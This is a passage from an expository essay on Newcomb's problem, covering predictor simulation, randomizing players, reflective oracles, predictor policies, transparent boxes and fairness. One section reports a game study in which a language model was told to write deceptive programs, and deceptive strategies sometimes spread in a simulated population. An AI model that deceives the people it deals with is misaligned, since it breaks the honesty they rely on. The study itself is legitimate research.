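*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) instead uses a shared device that shows both players a simulation of their own game, in which the simulated players watch a further simulation, and so on. Each time, the device has a small chance, say 1%, of not running the simulation. This makes the game strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated one. Players can sustain cooperation by defecting whenever they have seen the other defect in a simulation. But the same threat can enforce an unfair deal, such as one in which a player must accept being exploited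 whenever the number of nested simulations is divisible by ten.

### Programs written by language models

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had the language model Kimi-K2 write Python programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and for a game about collecting coins on a grid. They told the model either to maximize its payoff, to do so without deception or exploitation, or to deceive where useful. Each experiment had 10 runs of 10 rounds, and the model could read its opponent's previous program before writing a new one. The programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first round and later relied more on the history of play. In a simulated population where successful types spread, the plain payoff maximizers took over the coin game, while either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over the Prisoner's Dilemma, depending on the starting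 mix. In a separate test, language models read 239 strategies and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, predicted 88% of them correctly with the class names hidden. That is accurate enough to be useful to a cooperating program but far from the certainty of a proof, and the models made more mistakes about strategies that used randomness.

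## Choosing at random against a simulator

A player can toss a fair coin and take one box on heads and both on tails. If the predictor can't foresee the toss, any forecast has a 50% chance of being right, even if the predictor has read the player's whole program. This player doesn't need to know anything about the predictor or run its code, whereas a contrary player needs that code and enough computing power to finish running it.

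A fair coin also achieves less than contrary(), because it makes the forecast false only half the time, while contrary() makes every forecast false. A biased coin is even less effective. A predictor that knows the player one-boxes with probability p can forecast the more likely action and be right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. At p = 0.99, it is right 99% of the time.

A player who uses a biased coin can even work out the forecast. Neal gives an example in which half the players one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the groups apart, but can't foresee the results of randomizing, forecasts one-boxing for the first group and two-boxing for the second, and is right 80% of the time. A player in the first group who knows this can infer before randomizing, without running any code, that the forecast is one-boxing.

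Arif Ahmed's 2014 paper *Dicing with death* retells a story in which Death has predicted whether you will go to Aleppo or stay in Damascus, and is waiting for you there. If you pick a city yourself, you will almost certainly die. For a small fee, you can let a fair coin decide, which Death can't predict, and this cuts your chance of dying to 1/2. Ahmed uses the story against causal decision theory. Under that theory, if you are undecided and think Death is equally likely to be in either city, each city already seems to offer a 50% chance of survival, so the coin seems to add only the fee.

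### Where the randomness comes from

Tossing a coin protects the player from being predicted only if the predictor's simulation can't reproduce the toss. Some sources of randomness are much easier to reproduce than others.

Quantum measurements are the hardest choices for a simulator to predict. Constructor Theory's *Newcomb's Paradox* describes an automaton that opens one or two boxes to get as many puppies as possible. If the automaton is deterministic, a predictor who knows its initial state and the laws of motion can run a perfect copy. If it instead bases its choice on the measured spin of a particle in a superposition of two results, a perfect predictor would violate quantum mechanics, but an imperfect one could still know the probabilities.

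An ordinary coin offers less protection, because how it lands depends on the flick of the thumb and the movement of the air. A predictor that also simulates the player's surroundings, like Aaronson's, might reproduce the toss. But a small error in the simulated flick could change the result, so a predictor that simulates the player's reasoning correctly might still mispredict the coin.

A player can also randomize mentally. Neal's example is to take one box if the digits of the player's phone number add up to an even number. Few people know this sum before they work it out, so the choice is effectively random from the player's point of view. A predictor who knows the rule and the phone number can do the same addition. Aaronson's player, who counted the letters in a childhood memory, relied on the same kind of randomness.

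Language models are bad at randomizing without a tool, although they generate text by random sampling. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) told six models to choose between two letters with stated probabilities. When the odds were unequal and the models reasoned first, all six picked the more likely letter in at least 98% of their replies, although the odds were sometimes only 2 to 1. When the odds were even and the models could see their earlier choices, five of them switched letters 80 to 99% of the time, whereas a fair coin would switch half the time. A tool that supplied random numbers cut the average error from over 15 percentage points to 3 or less, but the models didn't always use it. In a version of matching pennies, Gemma 4 used the tool in only 7% of its decisions once one of the prizes was larger than the others. Foster estimates that even with the tool available, an opponent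 who knew the models' past choices could earn 4 to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the six.

Most software uses pseudo-random numbers. A generator takes a short random number, called the seed, and stretches it by a fixed rule into a long sequence that looks random. If the seed is part of the player's text, a copy of the player produces the same sequence and makes the same choice. If the seed is random and hidden, the predictor can't reproduce the sequence. A single round of Newcomb's problem needs only one random bit, so the player could use that bit directly instead of a generator.

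A short seed can make a player predictable over many rounds. Suppose someone plays matching pennies repeatedly, choosing moves with a pseudorandom generator and a 20-bit seed, which has 1,048,576 possible values. An opponent can run the generator on all of them and discard those that don't fit the moves so far. Each round eliminates about half of the remaining values, so very few are left after about 20 rounds, and the opponent can predict the rest of the moves. A 200-bit seed has about 10^60 possible values, far too many to try.

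*Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (Budinich and Fortnow, 2011) shows that playing the equilibrium for n rounds takes n random bits. If the players have only realistic computing time, far fewer bits can be enough for an approximate equilibrium, but only if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on them, and nobody has proved that they exist. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) shows that saving random bits this way requires one-way functions in every two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Without them, an efficient opponent can reconstruct the player's few random bits from the moves and then play the best reply.

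Choosing at random may also carry a penalty. Hubáček and colleagues cite a result by Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass that rock-paper-scissors can then have no equilibrium. Against an opponent who picks each move with probability one third, every move does equally well, so a player can avoid the penalty by always playing rock, but the opponent would then switch to paper.

### Learning the move or only the odds

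What a simulator learns about a player who chooses at random depends on whether it can reproduce the randomness. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these two cases in a setting where Bob sends a robot to play a game against Alice, and Alice can pay to analyze the robot first.

- With *pure-strategy simulation*, Alice learns the move the robot will actually make.
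- With *mixed-strategy simulation*, she learns only the probability of each move.

Either way, she then makes her best reply, and if several are equally good for her, she picks the one best for Bob.

Suppose Alice plays rock-paper-scissors against Bob's robot, and she can simulate the robot but not Bob. The robot uses an internal random number generator to play each move a third of the time. With pure-strategy simulation, Alice learns which move is coming, so she wins every time. With mixed-strategy simulation, she learns only that each move has a probability of one third, which is useless. Now suppose Bob instead has three robots, one that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors, and picks one of them at random. Both kinds of simulation now reveal the move, because Bob makes his random choice before Alice simulates the robot he picked.

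### A trust game

Kovařík and Hammond's main example is an investment. Bob's robot asks Alice to lend it $100,000, which it can use to make a profit of $40,000. If it cooperates, Alice and Bob split the profit. If it defects, it steals the loan. The payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first:

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

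If Alice trusts the robot, Bob earns more when it defects. She expects this and walks out, so both get nothing.

The game resembles Newcomb's problem, with Alice as the predictor and Bob as the player. Trusting corresponds to filling the opaque box, and cooperating to one-boxing. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) point out in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* that Newcomb's predictor follows a fixed rule, such as always simulating the player, while Alice decides whether simulation is worth its price.

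Suppose mixed-strategy simulation costs her $2,000. If the robot cooperates with probability r, trusting it earns her 20r − 100(1 − r) = 120r − 100 on average. Bob's average is 20r + 100(1 − r) = 100 − 80r, so he earns more as r falls, as long as Alice still trusts the robot:

| Cooperation rate | Alice's gain from trusting | Her gain after paying for simulation | Bob's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 18 | 20 |
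| 99% | 18.8 | 16.8 | 20.8 |
| 85% | 2 | 0 | 32 |
| 83.3% | 0 | −2 | 33.3 |

A robot that cooperates 99% of the time is still worth trusting, so Bob has no reason to send one that always cooperates. At 85%, Alice just recovers the $2,000 cost of the simulation. But once she has paid, she can't get that money back, so she will trust any robot that doesn't lose her more money on average. Bob can therefore set the rate as low as 100/120, or about 83.3%.

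At that rate, trusting the robot earns Alice nothing, so simulating it leaves her $2,000 worse off. She foresees this, so she doesn't simulate. Her remaining options are to trust the robot blindly or walk out. If she trusted it blindly, Bob would send a robot that always defects, so she walks out. Both get nothing, as they would if simulation were impossible.

Both would be better off with a robot that cooperates 90% of the time. Alice would earn 6 after paying for the simulation, and Bob would earn 28. But Bob has no reason to choose 90% over 83.3%, which is at least as good for him whatever Alice does.

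Kovařík and Hammond prove that mixed-strategy simulation fails in the same way whenever the robot sees Alice's move before acting, provided the robot never chooses a reply when another would be better for both sides. Bob can make the robot respond harshly to every move except the one he wants Alice to make. He then needs to give her only as much for that move as she could have secured anyway, so she gains nothing to offset the resources the simulation uses.

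Pure-strategy simulation avoids this problem because Alice learns whether the robot will defect this time. In the 2023 version of the game, cooperation earns each side 25, defection costs Alice 100 and earns the other side 150, and simulation costs 7. In one equilibrium, the robot defects 7% of the time, and Alice simulates it five times out of six and otherwise trusts it blindly. Blind trust earns her 0.93 × 25 − 0.07 × 100 = 16.25, and simulation earns her the same amount, 0.93 × 25 − 7 = 16.25. The other side gets 25 by cooperating and averages 25 by defecting, since defection earns 150 the one time in six that Alice doesn't simulate. With the 2024 payoffs and a simulation cost of 2, the same calculation gives a defection rate of 2% and gains of 17.6 for Alice and 20 for the other side.

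Making simulation cheaper doesn't make Alice use it more often, because her rate of five in six depends only on the robot's payoffs. Instead, the robot defects less often, since its defection rate is 1% for every $1,000 that simulation costs. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that cheap pure-strategy simulation can benefit both sides in a broad class of games where the only obstacle is that one player can't make a binding promise. In rock-paper-scissors and other games where one side's gain is the other's loss, it can benefit only the simulator.

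### When knowing the odds is enough

Mixed-strategy simulation can help both sides if Alice has a good alternative to full trust. Suppose she can also choose partial trust, perhaps by keeping the business somewhere with higher taxes and safer banks. Under partial trust, Alice and Bob each get 10 if the robot cooperates. If it defects, Alice loses 25 and Bob gains 25. The robot can't tell how much she trusts it.

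At a cooperation rate r, partial trust earns Alice 10r − 25(1 − r) = 35r − 25. Full trust earns her 120r − 100, which is at least as much only if r is at least 75/85, or about 88.2%. Bob prefers full trust, so he now has a reason to stop at that rate. Full trust then earns Alice about 5.9, more than the simulation costs.

With a cost of 2, there is an equilibrium in which Bob sends the 88.2% robot 92% of the time and otherwise sends one that always defects. Alice simulates about 31% of the time, then fully trusts the robot if it is the first kind and walks out if it is the second. When she doesn't simulate, she partially trusts whichever robot arrives. She earns about $3,400 on average and Bob earns about $17,200.

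Simulation can also help when the two sides have to coordinate. Suppose Alice and Bob must agree on one of two projects before they can work together, and they prefer different ones. By simulating Bob, Alice learns which project he will choose and how reliable he will be there. Kovařík and Hammond prove that both sides can then gain, if Bob would be hurt badly enough if Alice walked out after they agreed on a project.

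In some games, both players do better when the simulator learns only the odds of the other player's choices. The 2023 paper describes a joint business in which each partner earns 100, and one of them then protects the money with a four-letter password. There are 456,976 possible passwords, and a wrong guess means jail, so the other partner doesn't try to steal the money. With cheap pure-strategy simulation, that partner could learn the password, so the one who chose it would refuse to start the business. With mixed-strategy simulation, the partner would learn only that the password is random.

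### An oracle that can answer at random

Randomness also offers a consistent way to predict the contrary player. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, describe an imaginary device that any program can query in a single step. A query names a program and a probability p, and the device indicates whether the program returns 1 with a probability above p:

- If the probability is above p, the oracle returns 1.
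- If it is below p, the oracle returns 0.
- If it is exactly p, the oracle may return either at random.

The program in the query may itself use the oracle, even to make a query about itself. This lets us write a contrary player, with 1 standing for one-boxing and 0 for two-boxing:

```
def contrary():
    return 1 - oracle(my_code, 0.5)
```

contrary() must return 1 exactly half the time. If it returned 1 more often, the oracle would always return 1, so contrary() would always return 0, a contradiction. If it returned 1 less often, the oracle would always return 0, so contrary() would always return 1, which is also a contradiction. When contrary() returns 1 exactly half the time, the oracle may answer at random, and if it returns 1 half the time, so does contrary(). Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) that every reflective oracle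 must return 1 half the time in this case.

Earlier, contrary() could defeat any predictor that halted because the predictor gave the same forecast on both runs. The oracle, however, makes a new random choice for every query. If Newcomb's predictor fills the box according to one answer and the player contradicts another, the forecast is right half the time, as it would be against a fair coin toss. Querying the oracle 1,001 times and contradicting the majority doesn't help, since by the same argument the forecast is still right half the time.

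Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that one oracle can answer consistently about all such programs at once. For a single program, the oracle's answer jumps from 0 to 1 as the program's probability of returning 1 rises past 0.5. The only consistent answer for the contrary program is halfway between 0 and 1, which the oracle can give by answering randomly.

The oracle also settles cases where simulation would never end. A player who copies the forecast gets an answer at once, although three probabilities of one-boxing are consistent: 0, 1/2 and 1. The oracle determines which one applies. For a program that may run forever, a stronger version of the definition lets the oracle assign the probability of not halting to either output. A player who never halts therefore can't prevent a forecast, though the forecast may be arbitrary.

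Fallenstein and colleagues show that players who use the oracle to follow causal decision theory in a game play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In matching pennies, each player plays heads half the time, using randomness from the oracle. A halting oracle wouldn't be enough, because a machine with one can predict ordinary programs but can't always predict another machine with a halting oracle.

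Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, apply reflective oracles to players who learn about each other over many rounds. Each player needs beliefs that give some probability to the strategies the others use, but those strategies depend on the others' own beliefs. With a shared oracle, one class of strategies can contain every computable strategy and the best replies to beliefs about that class. Wyeth and colleagues prove that players with such beliefs approach an equilibrium when they repeat a known game.

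### What reflective oracles give up

A reflective oracle gives only the odds of what the contrary player will do, as mixed-strategy simulation does, and odds of one half don't help the predictor decide whether to fill a box. The oracle's random answers must also be unpredictable to the player.

No program can compute a reflective oracle's answers. Suppose a player could calculate, to within a third, the probability that the oracle returns 1 when queried about that player. The player could then return 0 if the result was above one half and 1 otherwise. This player is deterministic, so the oracle would have to return the player's actual choice every time. But the calculation is precise enough to reveal the oracle's answer, and the player would return the opposite, which is a contradiction. Leike and colleagues use a similar argument to prove that reflective oracles can't solve the halting problem.

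They also prove that a program can approximate one of these oracles. The program produces a series of guesses that get arbitrarily close to the oracle's probabilities, but its output never shows how close the current guess is. A real predictor could stop after a fixed time and use the latest guess. It would then be an ordinary program, so a player with enough computing power could run it and do the opposite of any forecast that the predictor didn't make at random.

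## What the predictor does when it cannot predict

A predictor that runs out of steps, finds no proof, or learns only that the player will toss a coin must still either fill the opaque box or leave it empty. The usual statement of Newcomb's problem specifies what the predictor does only when it forecasts one-boxing or two-boxing. The predictor policy has to cover the other cases, and how it does so can change the player's payoff by a million dollars.

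Nozick addressed part of the gap in an endnote to the 1969 paper, which says that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the player to randomize consciously. The player might flip a coin, for example, or choose according to whether the next object they happen to see is blue. Gardner's column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), which prints Nozick's response to readers' letters, includes the rule in parentheses in the statement of the problem itself. Later statements, such as the one in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), often leave it out. Even with the rule, the problem doesn't specify what the predictor does with players who are hard to predict for other reasons, such as contrary programs and programs that never halt.

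### Six policies

In the list below, a predictor "establishes" a choice if it correctly derives it, by simulation or by proof.

- *Empty by default:* the predictor fills the box only if it establishes that the player will one-box.
- *Full by default:* the predictor fills the box unless it establishes that the player will two-box.
- *No offer:* if the predictor establishes neither choice, it doesn't let the player play.
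- *Nozick's rule:* the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone it expects to randomize, and follows the usual two instructions for everyone else.
- *The one-half rule:* the predictor works out the probability p that the player will one-box, and fills the box if p is at least 1/2.
- *The p rule:* the predictor works out p and then fills the box with probability p.

The one-half rule matches a scoring method Neal mentions, which counts a forecast of one-boxing as correct if p is at least 1/2. The p rule comes from Aaronson, who described it on his blog in 2005, in a lecture on free will, and in a 2013 book.

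Some predictors in earlier sections already leave the box empty by default. One simulator forecasts two-boxing if its simulation has not finished after a million steps, and another predictor fills the box only if it finds a proof of one-boxing.

### What each player earns

Everyone who finishes the game takes the opaque box, with or without the visible $1,000. A player's average winnings are therefore

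1,000,000 × (probability that the opaque box is full) + 1,000 × (probability that the player takes both boxes).

The table applies this formula to five players. The predictor has a step limit, so it always finishes, and it predicts the two plain players correctly. The contrary player finds out what is in the opaque box, then takes both boxes if it is full and only the opaque box if it is empty. The randomizer tosses a coin, and the predictor knows the coin is fair but can't predict how it will land.

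| Policy | Plain one-boxer | Plain two-boxer | Contrary player | Player that never halts | Randomizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty by default | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $0 | $500 |
| Full by default | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $0 | $1,000,500 |
| No offer | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Nozick's rule | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $0 or $1,001,000 | $0 | $500 |
| One-half rule | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $0 or $1,001,000 | $0 | $1,000,500 |
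| p rule | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $500,500 | $0 | $500,500 |

The plain players earn the same under every policy, because the predictor can always predict them. This may be why so many discussions of the problem don't specify a policy. The player that never halts earns nothing under any policy, because it never takes a box, even when the predictor has put a million dollars in one under the full-by-default policy.

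The predictor can't establish either choice for the contrary player, because acting on the forecast would make it false. If the predictor leaves the box empty by default, the player takes it alone and gets $0. If the predictor fills it by default, the player takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. This player responds to the contents of the box, whereas the earlier program contrary() responds to the forecast. With no forecast to contradict, contrary() takes both boxes, so it would get $1,000 if the box were empty by default.

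Nozick's rule doesn't cover the contrary player, who isn't randomizing, so the predictor has to follow the usual instructions. Any forecast it makes is wrong, and the player's winnings depend on which one it makes. The predictor can't follow the one-half rule either. If it fills the box, the player takes both, so p was 0 and the box should have been empty. If it leaves the box empty, the player one-boxes, so p was 1 and the box should have been full.

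The p rule does have a solution. Suppose the predictor fills the box with probability q. The contrary player one-boxes only when the box is empty, which happens with probability 1 − q. The rule requires these probabilities to be equal, so q = 1/2. The player gets $1,001,000 half the time and nothing the other half, an average of $500,500. A random answer avoids the contradiction, as it did with the reflective oracle in the previous section.

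This solution depends on the player finding out the result of the predictor's random draw. A player who can calculate q but can't learn the result might one-box if q is below 1/2 and take both boxes otherwise. That player's p is 1 when q is below 1/2 and 0 when it isn't, so p never equals q, and the predictor can't follow the rule.

A player who doesn't know the predictor's policy has little reason to be unpredictable. By the earlier threshold, an unpredictable two-boxer does better than a plain one-boxer only if the probability that the opaque box is full is above 0.999, so the player would have to be almost certain that the predictor fills the box by default.

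### Choosing the best odds

A randomizer doesn't have to use a fair coin. The next table shows the average winnings for different probabilities of one-boxing. The values 0 and 1 stand for players who don't randomize.

| p | Nozick's rule | One-half rule | p rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.49 | $510 | $510 | $490,510 |
| 0.5 | $500 | $1,000,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.9 | $100 | $1,000,100 | $900,100 |
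| 0.99 | $10 | $1,000,010 | $990,010 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Under Nozick's rule, a player who one-boxes with 99% probability always gets an empty box and averages $10, while a player who is certain to one-box gets a million dollars.

Under the one-half rule, the best p is exactly 1/2, which earns $500 more on average than plain one-boxing. But if there is more than a 1 in 2,000 chance that the predictor will judge p to be slightly below 1/2, the expected loss is larger than that $500. In Neal's scoring, either forecast also counts as correct at exactly 1/2, so a predictor could leave the box empty without making a mistake. A player who one-boxes 51% of the time avoids the tie and still averages $1,000,490.

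Aaronson, in *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, introduced the p rule when a student asked whether flipping a coin offers a way out of the paradox. The player's draw and the predictor's draw are independent, so the average winnings are

1,000,000p² + 1,001,000p(1 − p) + 1,000(1 − p)².

The three terms cover a full box taken alone, a full box taken with the $1,000, and an empty box taken with the $1,000. The fourth outcome, an empty box taken alone, pays nothing. The sum simplifies to 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p), where p is the probability of one-boxing. Each percentage point added to p raises the expected payoff by $9,990, so the best p is 1. Aaronson concludes that randomness doesn't change the nature of the paradox.

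Causal and evidential decision theory still disagree under the p rule. A causal decision theorist says that the predictor has already filled the box with some probability q, which the player can no longer change. The average payoff is then 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0. Neal notes that evidential decision theory recommends p = 1 and causal decision theory recommends p = 0, which matches their advice in the ordinary problem.

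The p rule can make the predictor less accurate than if it always forecast the more likely choice. At p = 0.9, it is right 82% of the time instead of 90%. In general, its forecast is correct with probability p² + (1 − p)², which falls to 50% at p = 0.5. When a blog reader objected that nobody can predict a coin toss with complete accuracy, Aaronson replied that the predictor only needs to know p to give the player the average above. He made the same point about players whose choices depend on quantum events.

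### Transparent boxes

If both boxes are transparent, the player can see the forecast and contradict it without any code or computing power. The limits on calculation that protect the ordinary predictor therefore don't apply.

Neal mentions a similar version by Gibbard and Harper, in which the player first opens the opaque box, keeps its contents, and then decides whether to take the $1,000 as well. Robert Pitkin, a magazine editor and one of the readers in Gardner's column, proposed bringing a device that scans the boxes and taking only those with money in them. Nozick asked what would stop the predictor from accounting for the device.

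Someone who sees the contents before choosing can follow any of four rules. The first two columns of the table define them:

| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Winnings if the predictor forecasts the choice at a full box | Winnings if it forecasts the choice at an empty box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Take one | Take both | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
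| Take both | Take one | $0 | $1,001,000 |

These are the four rules from the discussion of the liar paradox. No forecast was correct there for the contrary player, and either forecast was correct for the obedient one. Neal therefore says such versions are not entirely coherent if the predictor has to forecast what the player actually does.

The usual version avoids both problems by fixing which choice the predictor must forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, credit the problem to Gary Drescher and state the rule this way: the predictor puts in the million if and only if it predicts that the player would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing two full boxes. That hypothetical choice has a definite answer for each of the four rules, even if the player never sees a full box. In code, the player's program takes what it sees as its input:

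```
def world():
    box2 = 1000000 if agent("full") == 1 else 0
    sight = "full" if box2 > 0 else "empty"
    return box2 + (1000 if agent(sight) == 2 else 0)
```

The first call to agent() is the forecast. For the contrary player in the last row of the table, agent("full") returns 2, so the predictor leaves the box empty. The player sees the empty box, takes only that box, and gets nothing. The forecast was still correct, because it was about what the player would do on seeing a full box. An onlooker may think the predictor was wrong, because the empty box seems to show that it predicted two-boxing.

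The last column of the table shows why the choice of hypothetical matters. If the predictor instead asked what the contrary player would do on seeing an empty box, the answer would be "take one". The predictor would then fill the box, and the player would take both and collect $1,001,000. The contrary player gets the same two amounts from predictors with fixed defaults: $0 if the default is to leave the box empty, and $1,001,000 if the default is to fill it.

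A predictor with a step limit still needs a policy for what to put in the box if agent("full") never returns.

Predictors can also make mistakes about the hypothetical choice. As *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) points out, a player who would have left the $1,000 next to a full box can still take it if the predictor wrongly leaves the other box empty. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Then:

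- taking one box if it is full and both if it is empty averages 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010;
- always taking both averages 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000;
- taking both if it is full and one if it is empty averages 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $10,010.

By these averages, it is better to be someone who leaves the $1,000 behind. But a player who already sees that the box is full can take either $1,001,000 or $1,000,000, and causal and evidential decision theory both recommend taking the larger amount. A predictor that knows this leaves the box empty for followers of either theory.

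Yudkowsky and Soares recommend leaving the $1,000. Under their functional decision theory, the player considers the effects of their decision procedure's output everywhere the procedure runs, including in the predictor's model of them. If the procedure produced "take both" on seeing a full box, the predictor would probably have left the box empty. Yudkowsky and Soares add that followers of evidential decision theory would pay for a blindfold in this game, because they lose the million if they see the contents, and that this is a strange thing for a theory of rational choice to recommend.

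They also argue that the game is equivalent to Parfit's hitchhiker, the problem Marion faced in the desert. Paying the driver after reaching town corresponds to leaving the $1,000 beside a full box. Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this difference to how the stories are told.

The argument is persuasive about which rule to adopt before the game, but less so about what to do once the player sees that the box is full, because the calculation still includes the possibility that it is empty. Someone who thinks a rational player should use everything they know will reject that calculation, while admitting that following it makes players richer on average.

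### Is it legitimate to penalize randomizing?

Neal considers Nozick's rule against randomizing unmotivated, since people often randomize in games. Neal compares it to a rule that leaves the box empty for anyone whose deliberation involves logarithms, which presumably everybody would find odd.

A defender of the rule can answer that a coin, unlike a logarithm, makes a player harder to predict. A predictor can simulate a player's use of a logarithm and get the same result, but it can't reproduce a coin toss it can't foresee. If every player decided by tossing a fair coin, such a predictor would be right only half the time. A problem that gives the predictor a near-perfect record must therefore assume that players mostly don't do this, and Nozick's rule makes that assumption explicit.

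This answer justifies a penalty for being unpredictable, but Nozick's rule penalizes a method of choosing. Suppose a player decides to take one box if the next object they see is blue, and the predictor has examined the room and knows that the object will be a blue chair. The choice is as predictable as any other, but under Nozick's rule the box is still empty. Neal's comparison with logarithms seems right in this case. A predictor that leaves the box empty by default would fill it here, because it can establish that this player will one-box.

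Neal's own analysis gives another reason for excluding randomizers. The standard problem assumes that the forecast is equally likely to be correct whichever choice the player makes. But Neal's player from the previous section, who one-boxes with probability 0.8, can infer that the forecast is one-boxing, so it is certain to be right if the player takes one box and wrong if the player takes both. Given this knowledge, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000 under both evidential and causal decision theory. The two theories no longer disagree, which removes the main reason for studying the problem.

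Neal responds by relaxing the assumption. The player can still think the forecast has an 80% chance of being right overall, as long as nobody asks for the chance given each choice. Neal also thinks most discussions can ignore the issue, since the usual arguments lead a player to prefer one choice and give no reason to randomize.

Most people are fairly predictable when they choose without a coin. Aaronson asked students to type a series of f's and d's while a simple program guessed the next letter. The program was right 70 to 80% of the time, and Aaronson couldn't beat it himself, even though he knew exactly how it worked. One student held it to 50% and explained that he had "just used his free will". A 70% success rate is far from near-perfect, but it is well above the 50.05% at which evidential decision theory starts to recommend one-boxing.

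Like the rule about randomizing, the stipulation that the player has no copy of the predictor's computer protects the predictor. When Aaronson stated it at the same lecture, a questioner asked whether the theory therefore included a monopoly on prediction. He answered that the predictor is a strange being, but that this is what the problem stipulates.

Such stipulations are fine in a thought experiment, as long as people don't apply the conclusion to players the stipulations exclude. An argument that one-boxing is best for a predictable player doesn't show that a player with a faster computer should also be predictable. Whether that player should be depends on the predictor's policy for players it cannot predict.

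### Fair problems

Gibbard and Harper, David Lewis and other critics have argued that Newcomb's problem unfairly punishes rational players. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that, informally, a problem is fair if the player's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the player does in that problem. A mind reader who gives a million dollars to followers of evidential decision theory runs an unfair game, because the prize depends on how people decide rather than on what they do. Yudkowsky and Soares consider Newcomb's problem fair because the predictor doesn't care how or why anyone one-boxes, "so long as you one-box predictably".

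The word "predictably" matters only when the predictor can fail. Suppose the predictor simulates at most a million steps and leaves the box empty if the player hasn't finished by then. One player returns 1 immediately, and another counts to a trillion and then returns 1. Both take one box, but the fast player gets $1,000,000 and the slow player gets nothing. This policy is unfair under a strict test, which requires that players who make the same choice get the same amount. It is fair only if being predictable counts as part of what a player does.

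The full-by-default policy fails the strict test in the opposite direction. A fast two-boxer gets $1,000, and one who first counts to a trillion gets $1,001,000, so wasting time earns an extra million dollars. If the predictor instead refuses to make an offer when it cannot predict, the outcome is fair among the players who receive one, because every forecast about them is correct and their winnings depend only on their choice. But a slow one-boxer gets nothing, solely because it is slow.

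Nozick's rule fails because of players like the one who looks for a blue object. Yudkowsky had made this point earlier by distinguishing two kinds of problem. In an action-determined problem, the payoff depends only on the act and what it causes. In a decision-determined problem, it can also depend on predictions of the decision, but not on the algorithm that produces the decision. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined without Nozick's rule, and adding the rule makes the algorithm matter. A two-boxer could reply that only action-determined problems are fair. By that standard, Newcomb's problem is unfair under any policy, since one-boxing pays a million dollars or nothing depending on a forecast that the act doesn't cause.

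The one-half rule and the p rule do better on the strict test. Two players with the same p have the same average winnings, whether they use coins, dice or quantum measurements. But the predictor has to be able to calculate p, and if it runs out of steps first, it still needs a default. Both rules also assume that the player has a fixed p before the predictor fills the box, which isn't true of the contrary player.

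With transparent boxes, the winnings depend on what the player would do on seeing a full box, even if the box is empty. The game is fair if "what the player does" includes choices in situations that never arise, but not if only the actual choice counts, because a player who always takes one box gets $1,000,000, while the contrary player also ends up taking one box and gets nothing.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. In their example, Fiona follows functional decision theory, and someone who owns a copy of her punishes anyone who takes the same action as the copy. The real Fiona always loses, and players who follow other theories might win. This seems unfair to Fiona, even though the punishment depends only on which action the player takes. They suggest that a better comparison would give other players a matching game against copies of themselves, but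 they don't know how to construct that game in general.

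## When the player can predict the predictor

A player that can run the predictor may do so to help it win as much money as possible, rather than to contradict the forecast. Such a player can end up with $1,000 where a weaker player, who can't run the predictor, gets $1,000,000. Decision theorists call this problem "agent simulates predictor".

A commenter in the discussion *Is agent simulates predictor a fair problem* believes that Gary Drescher, who devised the transparent-box game, distilled the agent-simulates-predictor problem from one about bargaining. A person and a program each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each side gets its own number in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The program can simulate the person completely. The person can't simulate the program, but knows that it predicts well and acts in its own interest, and so writes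 9. The program predicts this and writes 1, the only number that still earns it anything. The person therefore gets $9 and the program gets $1, even though the program is the better predictor.

### How the strong player loses the million

Vladimir Slepnev gave the Newcomb version a formal statement in 2011. The player has more computing power, and the predictor has stronger axioms. The predictor is again a program of its own, predictor(), which searches for a short proof of what agent() returns and leaves the opaque box empty unless it proves one-boxing. The player knows the text of both programs and can run predictor() to the end. It decides like this:

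1. It runs predictor() and learns the forecast.
2. If the forecast is one-boxing, the opaque box is full. One box pays $1,000,000 and both pay $1,001,000, so the player takes both.
3. If the forecast is two-boxing, the opaque box is empty. One box pays nothing and both pay $1,000, so the player takes both.

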